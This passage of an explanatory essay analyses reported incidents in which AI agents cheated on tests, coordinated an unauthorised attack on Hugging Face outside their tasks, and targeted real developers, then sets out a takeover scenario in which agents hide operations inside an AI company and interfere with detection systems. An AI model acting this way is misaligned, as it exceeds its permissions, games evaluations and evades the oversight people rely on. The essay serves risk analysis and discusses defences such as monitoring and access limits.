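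The incident also casts some doubt on one of Barak and Edelman's arguments. They saw no reason to worry that an AI programmer would deliberately do badly on one task to get higher rewards on later ones, because training rewards the system for each task separately. OpenAI's agents each had their own task too, but some put their own results at risk for the group. Many of them had little to lose, since they expected to fail anyway, and the projects lasted only days. Still, agents with separate short tasks pursued a shared project that outlasted some of them.

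It also isn't clear that the defenders won. A breakthrough on 11 July set off the attack, and within a day more than 90% of the agents already active on the board had joined. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Were the agents seeking power?

In both incidents, the agents seem to have been trying to complete or cheat on a test. METR found that the agents on the message board knew the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the exercise.

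It is less clear what the AISI agent thought it was doing to the maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning that the software website was probably real, but reports that it apparently thought the developers were part of the test. AISI's early analysis was mixed, and the institute couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A misunderstanding may explain some of the behaviour, but we can't tell how much.

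This conduct counts as power-seeking, but nothing in the two reports shows that the agents wanted lasting control over people. When a person steals exam answers, we don't normally take it as a sign that they would try to seize political power.

Grace makes a related argument that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, including Grace's own goal of a good romance, if it took no effort, but it is so hard that almost nobody should bother. Social weakness makes a takeover harder, so it should also make one less attractive to any system that judges its chances accurately. This difficulty gives little protection against smaller seizures of power, such as taking over the computer that marks a test, which are easier and may be enough to achieve the system's goal.

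A system that misjudges its chances might try to gain power too early. Luna expected to make a profit within three months, and an equally overconfident system might attempt something dramatic and fail in public. Better judgment would make a system more likely to succeed and more likely to wait until it could, so people might see fewer failed attempts as the danger increased.

### More time, but more access

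If AI is slow to learn how to deal with people, people have longer to study it, improve its training and secure their computers. They also get to see clumsy attempts, and can respond to them without having to predict the problem from theory. After July, for example, AISI began tightening its controls on internet access and building systems to monitor agents as they work, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks.

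The value of a failure depends on what people learn from it. Someone who hears about the 120 eggs may conclude that AI is harmless, when the fake accounts were the more relevant warning. Repairs can also mislead people. The dangerous ones work on this year's systems but fail on much more capable ones, because in the meantime people gain confidence and give AI more to do. If no repair worked at all, companies would probably have to stop using the systems.

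AI systems that seem useful and not very threatening are the easiest to deploy widely. Each new permission improves their starting position and is harder to withdraw once a company has forgotten how to do the work without AI. In the earlier example with ten steps, six such permissions nearly quadrupled the chance of success. A few years of delay could reduce the danger or increase it, depending on whether people use the time to secure their systems or to give AI control of more of them.

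Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the greatest danger is inside the AI companies. Cotra's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), describes a scenario in which agents set up a hidden operation on a company's own computers and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying chips and training better models, which the agents try to recruit. As staff hand over more of their work, the agents gain control of the company and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armies may also depend on these AI systems.

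For most of this route, the agents would need hardly any real-world competence, because the company would raise the money, build the data centres and keep the customers happy. The agents would mainly have to be good at software and at cooperating with copies of themselves, which were their strengths in July. They would also have to stay hidden from skilled people looking for them, which the July agents hardly tried to do.

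Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of starting such a hidden operation by early 2027, about six months after the essay. This forecast covers only the first stage, not a completed takeover. Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the July incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. That comparison is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are. The concern that later warnings may be less clear is easier to assess. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and investigators could still read most of what they wrote to each other. Agents trying to fool the investigators would have had a reason to write less.

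An AI company could respond by limiting what its agents can reach, keeping some of its monitoring independent of them, and having people check the most important changes. All of this takes time, and a company racing its competitors has little to spare. The head of an AI laboratory also has no reason to take away an agent's access to the code because it failed to sell candles, even though a shop owner would have good reason to keep the company card from it.
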